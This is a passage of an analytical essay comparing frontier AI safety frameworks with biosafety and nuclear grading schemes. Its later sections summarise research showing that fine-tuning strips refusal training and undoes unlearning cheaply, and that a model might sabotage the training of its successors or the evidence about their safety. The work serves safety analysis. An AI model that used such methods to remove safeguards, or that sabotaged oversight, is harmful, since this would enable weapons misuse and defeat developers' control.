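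Even the security table is only a default. The company may accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same level, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The IAEA's scheme for radioactive sources also combines default levels with reasons to depart from them, but a government regulator approves those departures, whereas here the company that built the model does. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in an online newsletter, welcomes the new thresholds and the stronger security standard but likewise criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

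### Five other schemes

In its February 2025 framework, Meta started with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help, and then asked how much a model would contribute to one. A model is "critical" if it would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. This grade combines the hazard, the use and the available safeguards, so a better safeguard could make a critical model no longer critical without changing what it can do.

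Microsoft's framework, from the same month, is closer to OpenAI's first design. Microsoft grades a model's dangerous capabilities from low to critical before mitigation. If a capability is rated high or critical, Microsoft applies safeguards and evaluates the model again, aiming for a rating of low or medium. This approach has the same difficulty with safeguards that leave the model's answers unchanged.

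xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits on benchmarks in 2025. One is that its deployed system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a test set. The limit applies to the system with its safeguards on, so it measures how well the safeguards work and does not reveal what the model knows. It is admirably clear but not very strict. If each rephrasing of a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get an answer with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI can block persistent users, but a precise limit can still be a weak one.

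The framework from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is the most similar to risk groups and biosafety levels. It sets capability thresholds and defines four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security. For each threshold, it specifies the deployment and security levels required for a model that reaches it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for frameworks and leaves the details to developers. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must define its own "systemic risk tiers", mainly by capability, include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. OpenAI wrote its three tiers partly to meet these requirements. The safety mitigations section of its public document does not assign particular safeguards to any tier, but that document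 only summarizes the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code.

The schemes compare as follows. The last three columns give the term, if any, that each one uses for the idea.

| Framework | What gets a grade | What the grade triggers | Hazard | Required safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The model without safeguards, then with them | Security from the first score; limits on deployment and development from the second | Pre-mitigation risk | None | Post-mitigation risk |
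| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability | Safeguards that vary by kind of danger; a halt at Critical | Capability threshold | "High standard" | Residual risk, without a grade |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Capability | A recommended security level; a review of deployment safeguards | Inherent risk | Security level; no scale for deployment | Residual risk, without a grade |
| Meta, 2025 | Contribution to a catastrophe, given possible safeguards | Release, restricted access or a halt | None | None | Part of the risk threshold |
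| Microsoft, 2025 | Capability before and after mitigation | Safeguards and review at high or critical | Pre-mitigation risk level | None | Risk level after mitigation |
| xAI, 2025 | The safeguarded system's test results | Permission to deploy | None | None | None; the test result stands in for it |
| G42, 2025 | Capability and safeguards, separately | A level on each scale of safeguards | Capability threshold | Deployment and security mitigation levels | No grade |
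| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Capability, mainly | Safeguards that the developer outlines for each tier | Systemic risk tier | Safety and security mitigations | Acceptable or not |

In four of the eight rows, "risk" mostly means a grade of hazard before any safeguards, as it does in NIH's term "risk group". A reader who sees "high risk" in two frameworks should therefore check whether each rating takes safeguards into account.

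### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Risk managers in other industries link danger to safeguards more formally, by pairing two kinds of indicators. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurement that tracks how large a risk is, and a key control indicator (KCI) is one that tracks how well the controls work. If the KRI reaches a set value, the KCI must reach a corresponding value. The organization chooses these values so that the residual risk stays below its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept.

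In an invented example, a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that once the model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the chance without safeguards would be 1 in 100. The safeguards must therefore cut the chance a hundredfold, which means stopping at least 99 percent of misuse attempts if every attempt is equally dangerous. The ability to guide a novice is the KRI threshold, and stopping 99 percent of attempts is the KCI threshold. A cautious developer would require more than 99 percent, because both estimates could be wrong.

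In the earlier notation, the KRI threshold is a cutoff on H, the KCI threshold is R, and the value testers actually measure is A. HSE made this kind of calculation for chemicals when it assumed that an enclosure cuts exposure a hundredfold. HSE could compare its predictions with air samples, but nobody has comparable data on how often AI models contribute to attacks.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, used this pairing of capabilities and safeguards in testing twelve developers' frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded quotations and reasons to support each score. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

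The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (the safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

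Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes the risk tolerance and the paired thresholds, is the area where the best existing practices fall furthest short. A company could copy most of what it needed to improve its governance from competitors, but much less of what it needed for the rule linking capabilities to safeguards. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A developer that never states how much risk it will accept cannot show that a safeguard is strong enough.

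Stelling and colleagues distinguish "containment measures", which secure a model against theft or escape, from "deployment measures" against misuse. This use of "containment" is narrower than in a laboratory. They found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards and rarely specified them in advance. For the risk of people losing control of a model, companies mostly described research directions.

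The frameworks now in use support this for both containment and deployment measures. For containment, Google DeepMind lists measures that each security level "may include", and OpenAI's 2025 framework had no security standard for Critical capabilities. For deployment, OpenAI tells its staff to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which is effectively a KCI threshold, but gives no figures. Its tables of deployment safeguards give examples, which OpenAI says should not be treated as a definitive checklist.

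I would not read much into small differences between the scores. Stelling and colleagues caution that scoring is subjective, that they looked more at whether commitments were present than at their quality, and that a company may not do what it has written. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the risk-management proposal they used as their standard. A company might reasonably reject that standard, since nuclear engineers learned what to measure over decades of operation, while AI developers are writing rules for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks since the study. But the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend on fine judgements, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current frameworks still use "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" without figures.

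OpenAI's leaders proposed a rough version of the pairing for the whole industry in December 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade press report. They suggested that a developer should prove it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. For the first limit, the safeguards test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

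Perplexity is easy to compute but a poor measure of any particular hazard, because a model that is good at virology can have the same perplexity as one that is good at poetry. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

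### Whether separate terms lead to a rule

One way to test a framework is to see what an outsider could predict from it. Suppose the outsider learns only that a model can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon.

The outsider could predict a fairly long list of security practices from OpenAI's 2025 framework, such as strict limits on access to the weights and independent audits, because OpenAI commits to requiring them. The outsider could also predict that there would be safeguards against misuse before release, but not how well they would have to work. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the outsider could expect a safety case, but would not know its content, and would probably expect security level 2+ unless the company used one of its exceptions. G42's thresholds would give a level for both security and misuse safeguards. Under Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks, the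 outsider would know that the company should hold back the model until it had reduced the risk, but would know little about how it should do that.

xAI's framework does surprisingly well on this test. It has no separate terms for the hazard and the safeguards, yet it has the most exact rule for deployment. Google DeepMind's first framework was the reverse, with separate scales and no rule connecting them. So a developer can have either one without the other. Separate terms make it possible to state a rule such as "this capability needs these safeguards", but somebody still has to decide what the safeguards are and write them down.

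The frameworks probably cover security more completely than deployment because a developer can choose protection against theft based on the hazard alone, as with nuclear material. The right deployment safeguards also depend on the context of use, which the developer may not know when it writes the framework. That is a fair reason not to publish a fixed list of deployment safeguards, but a weaker reason for not saying how well they should work. A developer could state what share of serious misuse attempts its safeguards must stop for a public release, set a different share for a release to vetted laboratories, and let its engineers decide how to meet them.

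## Several kinds of hazard and a single level

A frontier model can be dangerous in several ways at once, and to different degrees. A hazard profile lists a model's hazard class for each kind of harm, usually chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, automation of AI research, and sabotage by the model itself. Physical materials can have profiles too. The reactor fuel assembly described earlier is in Category III as nuclear material but needs no security level as a radioactive source.

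Developers usually reduce a hazard profile to a single level by taking its highest entry. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model was ASL-3 if it met the threshold for either misuse or autonomy. OpenAI's 2023 framework blocked deployment if a model scored high in any one category after mitigation.

### What the highest entry leaves out

In the notation used for pathogens, H becomes a list, and the level is its largest member:

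L = max(H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄)

Using the maximum has the advantage of never understating the worst single hazard. In an average, low scores would offset a dangerous one, so a model with a 3 for biological weapons and a 0 for everything else would average 0.75. A sum makes little sense without a common unit. The IAEA can add up the radioactive sources in a storeroom because it expresses each one as a multiple of the same kind of danger value, but nobody has a common unit for help with a virus and speed at AI research.

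A single level doesn't show which hazard set it, or whether any others are equally high. It also doesn't reflect how hazards combine. A model with moderate skill at both hacking and working unsupervised could be more dangerous than a model that is excellent at only one of them. Anthropic points out in version 3.0 of its policy that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

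The maximum can also stay the same while other entries rise. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, gives an example involving residual risk. Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Its rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Automated research stayed at "low". The highest of these ratings was therefore "low" both before and after, and a single figure would have hidden that two of the four had worsened. Anthropic publishes the ratings separately, so readers could see the change.

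### Two models with the same level

Suppose a developer grades each hazard from 0 to 3, where 3 means a model has crossed a threshold for severe harm. The developer has a science model, which anyone can use through a website, and a coding model, which its engineers and some business customers use to write and run software.

| Hazard | Science model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 3 | 0 |
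| Cyberattack | 1 | 2 |
| Automation of AI research | 0 | 3 |
| Sabotage | 0 | 2 |
| Highest entry | 3 | 3 |

Both are level 3, but they have only one strong safeguard in common:

| Safeguard | Science model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block help with weapons | Needed | Not needed |
| Vetting of biologists who want an exemption from the classifiers | Needed | Not needed |
| Strong security for the weights | Needed | Needed |
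| A written case that the model will not pursue harmful aims of its own | Not needed | Needed |
| Checks on the code the model writes for the developer | Not needed | Needed |

If level 3 includes all five safeguards, the developer does needless work on both models, and some of it inconveniences customers. If the weapons classifiers wrongly block 1 in 1,000 innocent requests and the coding model handles 10 million requests a day, users get 10,000 wrongful refusals a day. These refusals have no safety benefit, because the coding model doesn't have the hazard that the classifiers guard against.

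The developer might instead have written level 3 for biological weapons, because its models crossed that threshold first. The level would then include the classifiers, the vetting and the weight security. The coding model would carry the company's highest label while nobody checked its code. This is the worse mistake, since the label suggests that the company has already dealt with the danger.

Suppose an update raises the science model's grade for cyberattack from 1 to 3. The model needs new safeguards against hackers, but it was already at level 3, so a rule triggered only by a change of level would not require them.

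### When one number is enough

A single number can replace the hazard profiles without losing information if all the profiles can be ranked so that each model is at least as hazardous in every respect as the models below it. For example, models might always become dangerous in biology first, then in cyberattack, then in AI research. But the number has to be the model's rank, and the highest entry in a profile may not identify that rank. The profiles (3, 0, 0), (3, 3, 0) and (3, 3, 3) have different ranks, yet each has a maximum of 3.

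The maximum is also enough if the required safeguards depend on nothing else. Protection against theft comes close to this, because a thief who copies the weights gets all the model's abilities at once, and the security has to be strong enough for the worst of them. Let s(h) be the security that a hazard of grade h calls for. If s is the same for every kind of hazard, and a higher grade never calls for less security, then

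max(s(H₁), s(H₂), …) = s(max(H₁, H₂, …))

The developer can look up the security required for each hazard and apply the strictest, or look it up only for the highest hazard. Both methods give the same result.

This shortcut fails when different hazards require different kinds of safeguard. The developer then has to look up the requirements for every hazard and apply the strictest within each category of safeguard. In the example, each model then gets exactly the safeguards marked "needed".

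### The thresholds in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, worked in roughly this way. Anthropic set two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research:

| Threshold | Ability | Deployment safeguards | Security | Case about misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Not required |
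| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Not required |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | No increase required | ASL-3 | Required |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities | No increase specified | At least ASL-4 | Expected |

The evidence in the case about misalignment could cover the model's capabilities, how well aligned it was, and how the company monitored it.

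These requirements differ because the dangers have different sources. CBRN-3 mostly concerns customers who want a weapon, so it calls for safeguards on what customers can get from the model. A model that replaces a junior researcher works inside the company, where blocking questions about viruses would do little good.

A model that crossed both the CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 thresholds would have needed the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the ASL-3 security and the misalignment case. One security system could have met the security requirement for both thresholds. Neither threshold required ASL-4 safeguards, despite the 4 in "AI R&D-4".

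Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattack. It listed this as an ability to investigate and thought that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same skills. The table in version 3.0 has no row for cyberattack either. OpenAI does grade it and gave its Astra model a Critical rating for it in 2026. When a model's overall level is the highest of its grades, a hazard that isn't graded effectively counts as zero, so two companies with different lists of hazards could give the same model very different levels. Anthropic does restrict hacking in practice. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable has safeguards that prevent it from doing certain cybersecurity tasks.

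### Separate findings for known and new weapons

A single entry in a profile can itself be the maximum across several hazards. "CBRN" covers four kinds of weapon, and a model could be helpful with one and useless with another. In version 3.0, Anthropic limited its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and distinguished known weapons from new ones. In its 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, it calls the corresponding thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

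CB-1 covers almost the same ability as CBRN-3, but only for chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Version 3.0 described it as the ability to give significant help towards a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19 to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic later updated this threshold, and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the change.

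*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and could provide specific information that saved even experts substantial time. In June, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

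For most models, it is probably right to treat CB-1 and CB-2 as two levels on one scale, as version 2.2 did with CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. But a model could in principle help a specialist design a new pathogen and still be a poor guide for a beginner, who needs practical help at every step.

The distinction also affects the safeguards. A classifier meant to stop novices can concentrate on the routes to known weapons, but one meant to stop experts has to cover more advanced questions, and many of the people who ask those are legitimate scientists. For novel weapons, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. Readers could not tell from an entry that read only "biological weapons: high" which of these measures the model needed.

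### Sabotage and the model's position in an organization

Anthropic's heading for the thresholds in version 3.0 is "Capability or usage threshold". The word "usage" is there mainly for the sabotage row, where three conditions have to hold together:

- People rely heavily on the AI system.
- The system has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has a moderate capacity for working towards goals on its own and for subterfuge.

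A system crosses the threshold if these make it plausible that it could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Only the last condition describes the model. The same weights could be above the threshold inside Anthropic, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, and far below it when answering questions for an online shop. This entry mixes H with W. Under it, a control can also lower the grade. If engineers remove the model's access to the training code, the system may drop below the threshold while remaining just as good at deception.

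This mixture causes little trouble when a developer assesses its own systems, because it knows what access it has granted. But Anthropic expects that the threshold may eventually apply to systems in government, and a ministry that adopts a model cannot learn much from a grade based on how Anthropic's engineers use it. A profile that accompanies a model to other users would be more useful if it recorded the model's capacity for subterfuge and unsupervised work, and each organization then added how much it relies on the model and what access it grants.

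### The November 2026 finding on AI research

During 2026, the entry for AI research came to cover the pace of Anthropic's own progress as well as what a model can do. In February, under version 3.0, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in the later policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that its AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

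The two ways soon gave different answers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and amended the filing for its stock-market listing the next day. Zinner quotes the model's system card and the filing. In the card, Anthropic said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the filing, it said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

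Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. A single level for Mythos 5.2 could not express both. Anthropic could raise the level, but it would then be grading the model partly on what its successors might do. If it left the level unchanged, the public would have no sign that the company had crossed a threshold.

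The IAEA faces a similar problem when one room holds several radioactive sources, and it assigns the category to the room. Anthropic could likewise keep one record for each model and another for the company. That would suit its planned safeguards, most of which are company-wide. They include ambitious research on security and logs of all critical AI-development activity, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Staff would need these safeguards whichever model they were using.

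### METR's review

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic's progress had in fact doubled by then. The best independent evidence comes from METR. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR had much more access for the August report, including to a private version of it.

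In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and that Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

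METR also studied the company's progress up to October. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall best guess as a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

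Both ranges include 2, so these figures don't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Letting expectations count errs on the side of caution. It also makes sense because the measure lags. By the time a new model's scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over.

Outsiders, however, cannot check an expectation they have not seen. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, and that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to warn investors early, so the finding may be somewhat more cautious than its researchers' own view. According to ETV Bharat's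 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that an analysis of where the company stands against its policy would follow within weeks.

### Whether capabilities rise together

Profiles would matter less if all of a model's abilities rose together. A model that is better at programming is often better at biology too, so one measure of general ability might predict most of the profile.

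There is some evidence that the abilities of AI models tend to improve together. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Such an index would be of little use if the benchmarks moved independently. But the index doesn't show how closely skill with pathogens follows skill at AI research, and METR's estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure. To calculate the correlation between dangerous abilities, researchers would need comparable scores for many models, preferably tested without safeguards.

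Even if two abilities are highly correlated across models, many models would pass the threshold for one and fail the threshold for the other. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, the scores follow a joint normal distribution, and half of all models pass each threshold. The share of models that pass only one is then arccos(0.9)/π, or about 14 percent. With a correlation of 0.99, it is still 4.5 percent. The correlation is also likely to be lower among frontier models than among all models, because the full set includes old, weak models that do poorly on everything, which raises the correlation.

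The thresholds also differ in difficulty. In 2026 Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, and that Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold for AI research. These findings are compatible with abilities that rise together, since a model can pass an easy threshold long before a hard one. If models always crossed the thresholds in the same order, a developer could replace the profile with a single level. But training a model mainly for programming could change that order.

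General ability is more useful for deciding when to test. Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran its full set of tests if a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model fully tested, or after six months of improvements in training and in drawing out a model's abilities. It also let one easier test rule out both thresholds for AI research. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic assumed that it couldn't replace a researcher. That inference is fairly safe within one kind of work, but a model that failed those tasks could still be dangerous in biology.

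## Whether safeguards trained into a model belong to its hazard or its containment

An entry in a hazard profile grades what a model can do. But developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. This training changes the model's weights, so the same file holds both the ability and the refusal, whereas a ventilated cabinet is separate from the virus inside it. A scheme that records hazard and containment separately therefore needs a rule for whether a change to the model itself counts as lower hazard or as added containment. Biologists face the same problem when they deliberately weaken a microbe.

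### Weakened microbes and biological containment

An attenuated strain is a weakened form of a pathogen that causes mild disease or none. *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Assessment and Containment*, from NIH, quotes the agency's rule that certain attenuated strains may qualify for less containment than the parent's risk group suggests. So may strains shown to have irreversibly lost known virulence factors, the features that let a microbe cause disease. A strain more hazardous than its parent may need more containment.

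*Gradations of Risk*, a guide on the website of Meharry Medical College, gives typical reductions and the proof each one needs:

| Material | Usual level for the parent | Level after the change | What researchers must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructs with less than half the genome of an RG2 pathogen, designed not to replicate | BSL-2 | BSL-1 | The construct cannot infect new kinds of host, and the inserted material is safe to handle |
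| Weakened or defective RG3 pathogens | BSL-3 | Between BSL-2 and BSL-3 | The strain does not cause disease, and no dangerous contaminant is present |
| Weakened or defective RG4 pathogens | BSL-4 | Between BSL-3 and BSL-4 | The strain really is weakened |

Among contaminants, the guide treats the original pathogen as the main concern. A harmless strain gives little protection if the dangerous one is growing in the same laboratory and gets into its culture.

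The American government also removes some weakened strains from its list of select agents. It removed several vaccine strains of bird flu after laboratory and animal studies indicated that they did not cause disease in birds.

Proven attenuation can lower an organism's hazard class. The yellow fever vaccine strain, for example, is in RG2, while its parent is in RG3. But NIH treats biological containment as a control, even though it also changes the organism. Biological containment might use a host bacterium that needs a nutrient it will not find outside the laboratory. For the stricter grade of biological containment, NIH wants laboratory data showing that fewer than 1 in 100 million organisms would survive or pass on the engineered DNA under specified conditions.

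The two cases probably differ because attenuation makes an infection less harmful, while biological containment makes an escape less likely. Researchers test both in a similar way, by putting the altered organism in conditions where the change might fail.

### A test of persistence

The same idea gives a rule for AI models. A change to a model counts towards its hazard class if the change persists under the conditions a realistic adversary could create. Otherwise it is a control and belongs with containment. In the earlier notation,

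H(M) = max h(M′)

Here M is the model, M′ is any version of it the adversary could make, and h is the grade of that version with no safeguards around it. A safeguard lowers H only if it lowers the grade of the most dangerous version the adversary could make. The formula uses the maximum because an adversary looks for the change that works best, whereas a weakened microbe regains its strength only by chance.

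*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to assess the range of versions that other people could make. It also treats worst-case tests with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, as necessary before release.

The result depends on the attacker's resources. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of OpenAI's open-weight models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. That is a sensible upper limit, since an attacker who could train one would not need OpenAI's model.

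Anthropic assumed a poorer adversary in version 2.2 of its policy, which considered improvements that a "moderately resourced group" could make without much custom infrastructure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the systematic study of potential attackers as an underexplored part of misuse testing. Until developers agree on which adversary to assume, any definition of a hazard class should specify one.

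### Refusal training and output classifiers

Refusal training fails the test easily. Wallace and colleagues further trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0 percent, and it could keep its score on a general science benchmark.

An output classifier fails too, because it is a separate program. Someone who has the weights can simply run the model without it.

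Refusal training and classifiers are still useful when customers reach a model through the developer's website, because those customers cannot retrain the model or switch off the classifier. Both safeguards are part of the model's containment, even though refusal training is stored in the weights.

### Why developers test versions without safety training

One of OpenAI's evaluations uses long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the score was no evidence that it lacked the knowledge. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert level of about 20 percent. Some of that gain came from the biology training.

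In version 2.2, Anthropic therefore told its testers to assume that people might use prompts to get round a model's safeguards or might steal its weights. The testers were to use models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Anthropic also left a margin below its thresholds in case someone stole a model and improved it in the months after testing. OpenAI likewise tests capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses.

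Lowering a model's hazard class because of its refusal training would also be circular if the lower class called for weaker security. The weights would then be easier to steal, and thieves could remove the refusals that had justified the weaker security.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but a determined attacker might also make it more capable. Wallace and colleagues tried to make a model more capable in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's training methods, and compared the results with other models.

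The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal biology evaluation and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High capability threshold. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that was also given web browsing.

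In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. All the models scored 0 on simulated networks unless they received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which practice on hacking problems did not fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach High capability in either area, even after this training. This conclusion concerns hazard as the persistence test defines it, because it does not rely on the model refusing requests.

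The finding depends on how strong the attack was. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small sets of specialist data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the training data. They also compared their fine-tuned model with open-weight models that had not been fine-tuned this way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. They caution against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, since a series of small steps could eventually reach a High or Critical level.

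Even so, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have such test results from before its release. Developers have published no estimate of H in this sense for most of the others.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, whereas refusal training teaches the model to withhold it. Unlearning could therefore in principle lower the model's hazard class, as attenuation does for a microbe. The usual evidence that it worked is a lower score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a lower score does not show that the hazardous ability is completely gone.

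*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards trained into a model within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Its effect on biology questions faded quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a user could undo the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to harmless work. This change is far from irreversible by the standard biologists apply to attenuated strains.

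### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove dangerous text before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model received all the text. For the strictest version, the researchers removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Another version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents flagged by the list in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

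The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on this test, so they set aside questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' performance outside biology.

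The filtered models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

Filtering out half of the data is probably not enough to lower a model's performance in biology. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology.

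Filtering has two limits. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked dangerous knowledge but could still understand and use it when testers supplied it. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences withstood a combined attack. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specialist knowledge. In a hazard profile, filtering might therefore lower a model's rating for biological weapons but not for sabotage.

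### How much it costs to undo filtering

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what earlier safeguards withstood, but running them is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's training.

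O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the computing is cheap, but they think good data may be the real obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create. An attacker would have to find or assemble material on genuinely dangerous subjects, which could be harder still.

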